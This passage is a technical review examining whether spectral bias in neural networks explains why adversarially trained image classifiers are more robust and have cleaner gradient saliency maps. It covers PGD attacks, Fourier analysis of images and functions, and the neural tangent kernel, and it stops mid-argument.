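# Does spectral bias link adversarial robustness to gradient interpretability?

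## The proposed link and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "lorry". The network is differentiable, so we can compute how a score would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. These derivatives, displayed as an image, form a gradient map, which is a simple and common tool for finding which parts of a picture the output depends on. The map of an ordinarily trained classifier tends to look like television static. When researchers train the same kind of network to withstand small, malicious changes to its input, the map tends to show the edges and outlines of the object instead.

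This improvement is unintended, because adversarial training, the usual way to build such resistant networks, has no term for interpretability in its objective. For that reason, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) still call the effect surprising in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. One proposed explanation is spectral, meaning that it concerns frequencies. According to this explanation, an ordinary network learns rapidly varying structure that makes it easy to fool and its gradient map noisy, so removing that structure makes the network both more robust and easier to explain. The explanation is appealing because it attributes two effects to one cause, but it combines several claims that are easy to mistake for one when the word "smooth" is used loosely.

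### The first reports

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, did not begin with adversarial training. They trained small networks on images of digits and letters with an extra penalty on the size of the loss gradient, minimising

$$H(y,\hat y) + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\rVert_2^2 .$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly the predictions $\hat y$ match the labels $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalised networks were more robust to adversarial images, particularly images made to fool other networks, and their gradient maps looked cleaner. Ross and Doshi-Velez assessed the maps only qualitatively, as their pilot study with 11 people concerned adversarial images rather than gradient maps. For comparison, they trained networks on a mixture of clean images and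 images perturbed by a one-step attack. These networks had only "slightly more interpretable gradients", and Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that adversarial training works differently and does not improve interpretability much.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, reached a different conclusion using a stronger, multi-step attack. On MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a reduced version of ImageNet (a larger photograph collection), the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks followed features such as edges, while those of standard networks looked "very noisy". The team processed the gradients only by clipping and rescaling them for display. The stronger attack is a likely reason for the disagreement, though the architectures and most of the datasets also differed. Tsipras and colleagues described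 the experiments as "only exploratory", and in both papers the evidence about the maps was a set of pictures to judge by eye.

### Input gradients and adversarial perturbations

An input gradient is the derivative of one of the model's outputs with respect to each input pixel, and it matters which output. A logit $z_c$ is the raw score for class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_c$, and the loss compares those probabilities with the correct label. For the cross-entropy loss $L$ the chain rule gives

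$$\nabla_x L = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,\nabla_x z_c ,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The loss gradient is therefore a weighted mixture of logit gradients. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, expect most observations about one to hold for the other on that ground. The weights shrink towards zero when the model is confident and right, however, so a faint loss gradient may be a sign of confidence and nothing more.

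An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, distinguish the smallest change that flips the predicted label from the most damaging change within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$. The budget version solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

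with $\theta$ standing for the network's weights. The norm decides what counts as small. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so 3,072 values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Tsipras and colleagues allowed 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.314 in $\ell_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ budget lets every value move by 4 of 255 brightness levels at once. The $\ell_2$ budget is enough to move one value by 80 levels, or all 3,072 by about 1.4.

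A very small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\delta\cdot\nabla_x L$, so the input gradient determines an attacker's best step. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the best step follows the gradient and raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the best step is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$, which raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$. Because the sign discards magnitudes, a pixel with a negligible derivative moves as far as the most influential one, and an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can look quite unlike the gradient. Kim and colleagues analysed only $\ell_2$ attacks when they wanted perturbations that keep the gradient's direction.

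Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps. In the $\ell_\infty$ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack starts from a random point within the budget and iterates

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any point that has left the budget to the nearest allowed one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image and got nearly the same final loss each time. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying on gradients would do little better. Adversarial training then puts the attack inside the training loop:

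$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

At each training step, PGD perturbs the current batch of images to raise the loss, and a weight update then lowers the loss on the perturbed batch. When the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ is small, the maximum loss within that limit is roughly the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times a norm of the input gradient, so this training is closely related to explicitly adding an input-gradient penalty to the loss, as Ross and Doshi-Velez did.

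### Frequency in a picture and frequency in a function

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives it for a picture $f$ of $N_x \times N_y$ pixels as

$$F[k_x,k_y] = \frac{1}{N_xN_y}\sum_{n_x=0}^{N_x-1}\sum_{n_y=0}^{N_y-1} f[n_x,n_y]\; e^{-j2\pi\left(k_xn_x/N_x + k_yn_y/N_y\right)} .$$

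The magnitude of $F[k_x,k_y]$ is the amount of the wave that completes $k_x$ cycles across the picture and $k_y$ cycles down it. Four pictures of 4 × 4 pixels show how this works:

| Picture | Non-zero coefficients |
|---|---|
| Every pixel 1 | $F[0,0]=1$ |
| Stripes two pixels wide (each row 1, 1, 0, 0) | $F[0,0]=1/2$; magnitude 0.35 at $k_x=1$ and $k_x=3$, with $k_y=0$ |
| Stripes one pixel wide (each row 1, 0, 1, 0) | $F[0,0]=1/2$ and $F[2,0]=1/2$ |
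| One pixel 1, the rest 0 | All sixteen, each 1/16 in magnitude |

One-pixel stripes alternate as fast as pixels allow, so they have the highest image frequency, and two-pixel stripes have half that frequency. With four columns, $k_x=3$ is the one-cycle wave running the other way. Published spectra usually put zero frequency in the centre, so frequency increases outwards. The University of Edinburgh's *Fourier Transform* reference page illustrates this convention.

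Researchers apply the same transform to perturbations and gradient maps. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, takes perturbations from 20 steps of PGD, averages the magnitudes of their transforms over images and colour channels, and rescales each spectrum to the range 0 to 1. The rescaling makes models comparable but discards overall size, so a spectrum can show that a perturbation is fine-grained but not whether the gradient behind it was large.

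Function frequency, by contrast, is how fast the model's output oscillates as the input moves through the space of possible images. A full Fourier transform over thousands of pixel dimensions is infeasible, so Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, used proxies. One was to blend one test image gradually into another and record how quickly the predictions changed. The term "spectral bias" comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), where it refers to function frequency. The claim is that networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function first. Later papers use the term differently. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) applies it to the sensitivity of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to middle and high image frequencies. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation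 Methods* (2025) applies it to gradient explanations.

Two toy models show how much the two kinds of frequency can differ. The first is linear, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, with weights that alternate between plus and minus like the squares of a chessboard. Its output never oscillates as the input moves along any straight line, but its gradient map is the chessboard pattern, which has the highest possible image frequency. The second is $f(x)=\sin(\omega\,\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average brightness and $\omega$ is large. Its output oscillates rapidly as the image brightens, but every pixel has the same derivative, so the gradient map is a uniform grey.

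### Three things called "smooth"

The same two models separate three properties that go by one name.

- **A small gradient.** The output changes little under any small perturbation. Ross and Doshi-Velez mean roughly this when they write of smooth input gradients with few extreme values.
- **Low curvature.** The input gradient changes little between nearby inputs, whatever its size. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues discuss the related geometry of flat and curved decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted class changes.
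- **Spatial smoothness.** The gradient map has little energy at high image frequencies. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, use the word in this sense.

The chessboard model has no curvature, but its map is the least spatially smooth possible. Dividing its weights by a hundred makes the gradient small without changing the pattern. The sine model has high curvature and a perfectly smooth map. Sparsity, which Lunk and colleagues set out to explain in robust models, is a separate property. A sparse map is close to zero at most pixels. A lone bright pixel, as in the last row of the table, is sparse but spreads its energy evenly over every image frequency, so a map can look clean to a person without being smooth in any spectral sense.

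### The hypothesis as five links

1. Training favours some function frequencies over others.
2. The high frequencies that a standard model nevertheless retains make it fragile.
3. Adversarial training removes them.
4. The gradient map becomes spatially smooth as a result.
5. A smooth map explains the model better.

Each link can be false even if the others are true. Spectral bias describes the order in which a network learns frequencies, so it doesn't determine how much high-frequency structure the trained network contains. A network also may not have a single typical frequency. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that, as training went on, predictions varied more slowly between images of the same class and faster between images of different classes.

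The claim that high frequencies cause fragility (link 2) is disputed. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* supports it for CLIP, tracing the model's weakness to middle and high image frequencies that produce steep gradients. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) provides evidence against it, reporting that PGD attacks on models that answer questions about images succeed whether they are confined to low or to high frequencies. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) found no gain in robustness from a filtering method meant to change which image frequencies a network relies on, but the method did not cleanly shift that reliance, which weakens the test. All three results concern image frequency, so applying them to function frequency requires a further argument.

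Adversarial training might also shift the weakness to lower frequencies instead of removing it (link 3). In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), the middle and high frequencies of adversarial images harmed standard models, while the low and middle frequencies harmed robust ones. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than standard ones, and argued that the decision boundaries of robust networks can be more complicated. Both points are hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial training removes complexity.

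The chessboard model shows that a slowly varying function does not necessarily have a smooth gradient map (link 4). Mehrpanah and colleagues offer a theorem to connect the two for data such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The cause may also be something other than frequency. A rival explanation is that robust gradients point along directions in which natural images vary. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that the gradients' resemblance to these directions peaks at intermediate robustness and then declines.

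The step from a smooth map to a better explanation (link 5) relies on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model's output depends on. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only plausibility. Kim and colleagues had already raised the same worry about gradient maps. Their example was Guided Backpropagation, which alters the gradient as it passes back through the network. It produces crisp pictures, but earlier work had shown that these are partial reconstructions of the input, unrelated to the decision.

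Ross and Doshi-Velez similarly objected that smoothing the gradients of an unchanged network may hide background pixels to which the network is still sensitive. Adversarial training avoids this objection because it changes the network instead of smoothing its gradients. But the cleaner map then comes from a different network and does not explain the standard one.

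## Spectral bias: which functions networks learn first

The spectral explanation starts with the order in which a network learns different frequencies. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a network on a sum of ten sine waves and tracked when each frequency appeared in the output. The waves completed 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles on the interval from 0 to 1. The network had six layers of 256 units with the ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. They trained it for 80,000 steps on 200 evenly spaced points and took a Fourier transform of its output every 100 steps.

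The low-frequency components reached their target amplitudes first, even when the highest-frequency component had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so the network was not simply fitting the largest component first. When Rahaman and colleagues added random noise to the trained weights, the high-frequency components of the output shrank much more than the low-frequency ones. They concluded that a network can express high frequencies only if its weights are finely tuned to work together.

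### Learning order in image classifiers

For images, the evidence has to be indirect. Rahaman and colleagues took two classes of MNIST digits and added a wave, $\sin(k\lVert x\rVert)$, to the labels, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the Euclidean length of the image vector. A low-frequency wave hurt performance on clean validation labels. A high-frequency wave barely changed the best validation score, because the network learned the true labels before it began to fit the wave.

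*Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) independently reported the same order, under the name "frequency principle". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested it on larger networks in *Frequency Principle*. In one test, they projected each image onto the direction in which the dataset varies most, then took a one-dimensional Fourier transform of the labels and the network's outputs along that direction. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error fell first at low frequencies.

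A single line through thousands of dimensions is a small sample, so Xu and colleagues added a coarser test that covers all directions at once. They smoothed each label by averaging it with the labels of nearby images,

$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{C_i}\sum_j y_j\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ sets the width of the neighbourhood and $C_i$ makes the averaging weights sum to one. Whatever the smoothing removed counted as high frequency. They split the network's outputs in the same way and compared the two errors during training. The low-frequency error fell much faster in a small convolutional network and in VGG16, a standard 16-layer image classifier.

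Both datasets make this result more likely because their labels vary mostly at low frequencies along the directions that Xu and colleagues examined. Xu and colleagues contrast these datasets with the parity function, whose output changes sign whenever a single input does. The function's power lies at high frequencies, and a network that fits a sample of it does badly on the remaining inputs.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended the label-noise method to ten classes and more modern CIFAR-10 networks. The networks fitted sufficiently slow waves almost immediately but never fitted sufficiently fast ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily. The bias therefore exists in realistic classifiers, but its strength depends on the model.

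### The shape of the data

A function's frequency also depends on where we measure it. Natural images occupy a small, curved part of the space of all pixel values, often called the data manifold. A function can change quickly along the manifold and slowly through the surrounding space.

Rahaman and colleagues isolated this effect with data on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. A point's position along the curve is $z$, running from 0 to 1, and its coordinates are

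$$\gamma_L(z) = \left(1+\tfrac12\sin 2\pi Lz\right)(\cos 2\pi z,\ \sin 2\pi z),$$

so $L$ is the number of petals and $L=0$ gives a circle. The target was again a sum of sine waves in $z$, now with 20 to 200 cycles around the curve. As they added petals, the network learned the high frequencies sooner and the spectral bias weakened.

This follows from the chain rule. A wave of frequency $k$ in the plane, sampled along the curve, has a local frequency equal to $k$ times the speed at which the curve moves in the wave's direction. On a flower with 20 petals, the curve moves up to about ten times as fast as on the circle. A function that varies slowly in the plane can therefore vary quickly as a function of $z$. By the same reasoning, an image classifier could separate two classes sharply along the manifold without oscillating rapidly in pixel space.

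The flower experiment also shows that the training data determine little about how a network behaves elsewhere in the space. Two networks that differed only in their initial weights both classified points on a 20-petal curve almost perfectly, yet they disagreed over large areas away from it. An adversarial perturbation can move an input off the manifold, and we cannot infer how the function behaves there from measurements of learning order on the data.

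### The kernel account

For very wide networks there is a derivation of the learning order. Take a network $f(x;\theta)$ with training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, labels $y_i$ and the squared loss

$$\Phi = \tfrac12\sum_i \left(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\right)^2 .$$

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, $d\theta/dt = -\eta\nabla_\theta\Phi$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Write $u_i$ for the current output on image $i$. By the chain rule,

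$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\sum_j H_{ij}\,(u_j-y_j), \qquad H_{ij} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

These gradients are with respect to the weights, not the pixels. The entry $H_{ij}$ measures how much a weight update that raises the output on image $j$ also raises the output on image $i$. The matrix $H$ is the neural tangent kernel evaluated on the training set.

In a sufficiently wide network the weights move so little that $H$ stays nearly constant. The equation is then linear, and the error splits into independent parts. If $v_i$ is an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, then

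$$v_i\cdot\big(u(t)-y\big) = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\; v_i\cdot\big(u(0)-y\big).$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the training images, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ sets how fast that pattern disappears. At $\eta t=5$, a pattern with $\lambda=1$ has $e^{-5}\approx0.67\%$ of its initial error left, while a pattern with $\lambda=0.01$ has $e^{-0.05}\approx95\%$ left. The second pattern doesn't reach 0.67% until $\eta t=500$.

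Fast patterns have small eigenvalues because they assign opposite errors to neighbouring images. Neighbours respond similarly to a weight update, so the corrections mostly cancel. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) derives the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network with data spread evenly around a circle. The eigenvectors are sines and cosines, and the eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$, where $k$ is the frequency. The hundredfold difference in eigenvalue in the example therefore corresponds to a tenfold difference in frequency.

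Basri and colleagues tested the prediction that training time grows as $k^2$ by counting the training passes needed to cut the error to 5% of its initial value. They measured exponents of 1.94 for a two-layer network, 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers and 2.11 for a ten-layer residual network, in which shortcut connections skip over layers. For data on an ordinary sphere, the predicted exponent is about 3, and they measured 2.87 and 3.13. Their calculations suggest that in $d$ dimensions the time grows roughly as $k^d$ at high frequencies. This rate does not directly apply to photographs, which are far from evenly spread over a sphere in pixel space.

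### Limits of the approximation

The theorem behind the exponential decay requires a width that grows with the seventh power of the number of training examples. For the 1,001 points in Basri and colleagues' experiments, that factor alone is about $10^{21}$ units. Their two-layer network on the circle had only 4,000 units, yet its learning times still followed the theory closely. The width condition is evidently sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem does not explain why practical networks behave as predicted. Basri and colleagues left open whether the theorem is relevant to large real-world systems.

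The analysis holds only if a linear approximation of the network around its initial weights stays accurate throughout training. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), a review, calls this the linear regime. Practical networks can leave it by learning new internal features, which changes $H$ during training. *Spectral Reach* (2026) compares such networks with linear models trained on frozen features. The feature-learning networks fitted patterns with small eigenvalues that the linear models could not. They still learned dominant patterns before weaker ones, but a calculation with a fixed kernel would underestimate how far into the weaker ones they get.

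Nor does the order always run from low frequency to high, even where the kernel stays fixed:

- Basri and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added inside each unit) cannot represent odd frequencies from 3 upwards. It can learn $\cos 4\theta$ but not $\cos 3\theta$.
- *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint* (2019) constructs a case in which the component with $k=5$ converges before the one with $k=1$, because the kernel's eigenvalues rise before they fall.
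- *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) finds that deep networks learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5, while shallow networks do not.
- *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes data features centred on a non-zero frequency $\mu$. Frequencies near $\mu$ then come first.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* treats spectral bias as a bias towards the main directions of variation in the data. In many datasets these directions coincide with low frequencies, but they need not. The strength of the bias also depends on the architecture. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), ReLU networks have a weaker bias than networks with smooth activations, because each unit can put a kink in the function. Engineers can weaken the bias, for instance by feeding the network sines and cosines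 of its inputs, as in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (2020).

Recent work on large image models mostly measures something else. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied versions of the image-and-text model CLIP further trained on CIFAR-10. They blended one frequency band from one picture into another and recorded how much the class scores changed along the way, relative to the change in the picture. The table gives their results for the unmodified architectures.

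| Image encoder | Sensitivity to low image frequencies | Sensitivity to high image frequencies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 2.64 | 0.83 | 3.18 |

Chang and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a preference for simple functions. But the ratio concerns image frequency, so by this measure even the linear chessboard model from the previous section would count as extremely complex. The variation between encoders still shows that large models trained for the same task can depend on quite different image frequencies.

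In *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023) search for the few Fourier components of each image that a trained classifier needs to give the same answer. The resulting map shows which components the classifier uses, but not the order in which it learned to use them.

### Why a low-frequency bias can leave a network fragile

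If networks fit slowly varying functions first, it is puzzling that tiny perturbations can change their answers. Xu and colleagues mention that a function with strong high frequencies can be expected to have adversarial examples. One possible explanation is that a high-frequency component can be too small to matter for the training error and still dominate the gradient.

Consider a ripple $a\sin(kx)$ with amplitude $a$ and frequency $k$ (in radians per unit of $x$). Its steepest slope is $ak$. In

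$$f(x) = \sin x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x),$$

the ripple contributes one ten-thousandth as much as the slow wave to the average squared output, but its steepest slope is 10 and the slow wave's is 1. Someone who looked only at the outputs would call the function smooth, while its gradient would look like noise.

ReLU networks always have some high-frequency content, because they consist of linear pieces joined at flat faces. Rahaman and colleagues calculated how quickly a ReLU network's Fourier transform decays with frequency $k$. In almost every direction through a $d$-dimensional input space, it falls as $1/k^{d+1}$, which is extremely fast for images because $d$ is large. Perpendicular to the faces, it can fall as slowly as $1/k^2$. Taking a derivative multiplies the component at frequency $k$ by $k$, so the slope's spectrum in those directions can fall as slowly as $1/k$. This slow decay occurs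 because the slope jumps where two linear pieces meet.

Lin, Ahmadi and Jiang (2019), in *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, attribute adversarial fragility to this remainder. They note that a layer of 1,000 units can divide a 200-dimensional input space into more than $10^{200}$ regions, nearly all of which contain no training image. The loss does not directly constrain the function in these empty regions. A small perturbation can cross many region boundaries and reach a region where the output is far from what the nearby training images suggest. However, all the regions share the same weights, so the function cannot take arbitrary values in each one, a gap in the argument that Lin and colleagues partly acknowledge.

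Adversarial images do not seem to sit in isolated pockets either. Rahaman and colleagues searched for paths from adversarial CIFAR-10 images to real training images of the class that the network assigned to the adversarial images. For every pair they tried, they found a path along which the network's prediction stayed the same, and on average the paths were only 3% longer than a straight line. This suggests that the network's mistakes extend over wide, connected areas. It does not refute Lin and colleagues, because decision regions are much larger than linear regions.

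Another difficulty with the ripple explanation is that a steep ripple can't move the output very far. The ripple in the example above shifts $f$ by at most 0.02 from trough to peak, however large the gradient, and that would flip only the decisions closest to the boundary. A single ripple therefore explains a noisy gradient map better than it explains a successful attack.

Many ripples together can change the output more than one can. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values. Suppose the output contains a separate ripple in each of them, with amplitude 0.00001, frequency about 801 and unrelated phases. On an ordinary image the ripples largely cancel, leaving a total of roughly 0.003. An attacker who can change each value by up to 1/255 can push every ripple to its peak, which raises the total to 1.5. In this case most of the damage comes from coordinating small effects across many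 dimensions.

That coordination does not require any oscillation. Lin and colleagues quote an older explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), who attributed adversarial examples to models being "too linear, rather than too nonlinear". Let the output be $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the gap between the scores of two classes, and let all 150,528 weights have magnitude 0.001. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255, the worst perturbation moves each value in the direction of its weight's sign and shifts the output by

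$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59 .$$

A perturbation of the same size with random signs typically shifts it by about 0.0015, so the model would appear stable if tested with random noise.

The effect of a 0.59 shift depends on how much the output varies between real images. If all the weights are positive, the output ranges from 0 for a black picture to about 150 for a white one, and 0.59 hardly matters. If the signs alternate like a chessboard, the contributions of neighbouring pixels in a photograph nearly cancel, so the output stays close to zero and the same shift could reverse most decisions. Both functions are linear, so function frequency cannot explain the difference.

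### From learning order to robustness

The kernel account makes the linear case harder to reconcile with the spectral explanation, because spectral bias favours linear functions, which can be fragile without oscillating. On the circle, the component with $k=1$ is a linear function of the two coordinates. In Basri and colleagues' formula for networks with bias terms, this component has the largest eigenvalue, about 0.23, so a network learns it fastest.

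Spectral bias predicts which errors remain after a given amount of training. Networks usually fit the quickly varying parts of the labels last, and Basri and colleagues infer that stopping early selects a smoother function. This prediction concerns the size of errors on the training data, whereas robustness depends on how far the output can move when an attacker combines slopes in every input direction, including directions in which the data never vary. A network can therefore have very little error at every frequency and still have a large gradient.

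The direction of the effect is uncertain too. Chang and colleagues' CLIP models were generally less accurate under PGD attack when they were more biased towards low image frequencies, the opposite of what the simplest version of the hypothesis would suggest.

The ripple and linear explanations imply different effects of smoothing. Lin and colleagues propose a defence that averages a network's output over a small neighbourhood of the input. This averaging flattens a fast ripple but leaves a linear function unchanged, because the increases on one side of the point cancel the decreases on the other. To the extent that the linear explanation accounts for the fragility of real classifiers, removing high function frequencies would not make them robust.

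## From the frequency of the function to the frequency of the gradient map

High function frequencies in a network do not necessarily make its gradient map look noisy, because the map's appearance depends on image frequency. The chessboard model and the sine model from the first section are opposite extremes, and one formula covers both.

### The length and the pattern of a wave

Take a picture $m$, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to one, and let the output be a wave in that direction:

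$$f(x)=\sin(k\,m\cdot x),\qquad \nabla_x f = k\cos(k\,m\cdot x)\;m .$$

The number $k$ sets how fast the output oscillates as the input moves along $m$. The gradient map is the picture $m$ multiplied by a single number, so it has the same image frequency as $m$ for any value of $k$.

Let $m$ be a uniform grey picture of 224 × 224 pixels, so every entry is 1/224. Brightening an image from black (0) to white (1) raises $m\cdot x$ from 0 to 224. With $k=2\pi$, the output passes through 224 full cycles, and at every step the gradient map has the same value at all pixels. A larger $k$ gives more cycles and larger derivatives, but the map stays uniform.

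If the entries of $m$ alternate between 1/224 and −1/224 like a chessboard and $k$ is very small, the sine is almost a straight line over the range of real images. The model is then practically the linear chessboard classifier, whose output never oscillates and whose gradient map is a chessboard for every input.

The same separation holds for any function that has a Fourier transform over the space of images:

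$$f(x)=\int \hat f(\omega)\,e^{i\omega\cdot x}\,d\omega,\qquad \nabla_x f(x)=\int i\,\omega\,\hat f(\omega)\,e^{i\omega\cdot x}\,d\omega .$$

Each wave vector $\omega$ has one entry per pixel, so we can display it as a picture. Function frequency is the length of $\omega$, while image frequency depends on how its entries are arranged. We can change the length without changing the pattern by doubling every entry, or do the reverse by shuffling the entries. The gradient map is a weighted sum of these pictures.

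Xu and colleagues had to define the two frequencies separately before stating their frequency principle, which concerns only the frequency of the function. Five years later, *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) reported that the two were still widely confused. It adds that the image frequencies a model learns first depend on the dataset and are not necessarily low.

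### Noisy maps from linear models

Common network parts can produce something similar to the chessboard classifier. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a convolution with stride 2, which slides a small filter across the image two pixels at a time. The filter has the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the function adds up all its responses to a 16 × 16 image. This function is linear, and its gradient map repeats the four weights across the whole image, so one pixel in four is −1 and the rest are 1. A Fourier transform of the map gives four nonzero coefficients of equal size, one at zero frequency and three at the highest frequency the grid allows (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). Three quarters of the map's energy is therefore at the highest frequencies.

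Training can also push a linear classifier towards fine detail. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that in natural images the amplitude of a Fourier component is roughly proportional to $1/q$, where $q$ is its image frequency. Its variance therefore falls as $1/q^2$. Fisher's linear discriminant, the standard linear rule for separating two classes with the same covariance, divides the difference between the class averages by the variance. This is exact for each component if the components are uncorrelated. If the difference between the averages also shrinks as $1/q$, the weight grows in proportion to $q$, so a component with 50 cycles across the picture gets 50 times the weight of a component with one cycle. The classifier needs large weights to use fine detail because fine detail varies so little from picture to picture.

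Gradient descent learns those weights last, because with a squared loss a linear model fits each component at a rate proportional to its variance. Stopping training early would therefore leave a smoother gradient map. This learning bias acts directly on image frequency, even though the model's output never oscillates.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested how the two frequencies interact in real networks by perturbing the CIFAR-10 training labels with a wave $\sin(2\pi f\, x\cdot F_k)$, where $F_k$ is a diagonal stripe pattern of image frequency $k$. This let them set the function frequency $f$ and the image frequency $k$ independently. With $f$ held at 0.038, a wide residual network fitted the wave most readily when the stripes had a low but non-zero image frequency. The researchers suggest several possible causes without choosing between them: training images are denser in those directions,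 natural images contain little fine detail, or convolutional architectures favour coarse patterns regardless of the data. Whichever is right, the relation between the two frequencies in trained networks depends on the data and the architecture, so changing either could weaken it.

### What differentiation does to a spectrum

The factor $\omega$ in the formula for the gradient multiplies the amplitude of each component by its frequency, and its power by the frequency squared. For example, the derivative of $\sin(kx)$ is $k\cos(kx)$. The faint ripple in the previous section's example dominated the slope because it has a hundred times the slow wave's power in the derivative.

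*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* uses this fact to explain noisy gradient maps. It treats the log-probability of a class as the function and describes the gradient as a high-pass filter, which exaggerates the features to which the model responds at high frequency. Averaging the gradient over perturbed copies of the input acts as a low-pass filter, so the two together pass a middle band of frequencies.

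That paper calls the exaggeration a "spectral bias", which is easy to confuse with the learning bias described in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. The learning bias favours low frequencies, whereas the gradient's bias favours high frequencies and does not come from training, so it applies equally to an untrained network or a formula written by hand.

The argument doesn't yet explain a noisy picture, because the frequencies that differentiation amplifies are those of the function. The paper states that its Fourier transform runs along the brightness of each pixel, not across the picture, and it reports only an empirical tendency for function frequency and spatial frequency to go together. In the wave with a uniform $m$, differentiation multiplies the output by $k$, but the gradient map stays flat however large $k$ is.

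The other reason is that the squared-frequency rule describes an average over inputs. A gradient map is computed for one image, where the contributions of different components can cancel because they have different signs. A component contributes nothing at an input where it peaks, because its slope there is zero. A high-frequency component dominates the gradient at most inputs, but we can't infer its strength from a single pixel of a single map.

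### A bridge for correlated pixels

Researchers had suspected sharp transitions in the function well before this spectral work. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three hypotheses for the noise. The first is that the noise accurately reflects what the network does. The second is that the score flattens out near important features, which leaves them with small gradients. The third is that ReLU and max-pooling make the score piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps from piece to piece. However, jumps in the gradient between nearby inputs do not by themselves imply jumps between neighbouring pixels in the gradient map.

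Mehrpanah and colleagues proposed a way to get from one to the other. The idea is easiest to see in a model simpler than theirs, which handles each pixel separately:

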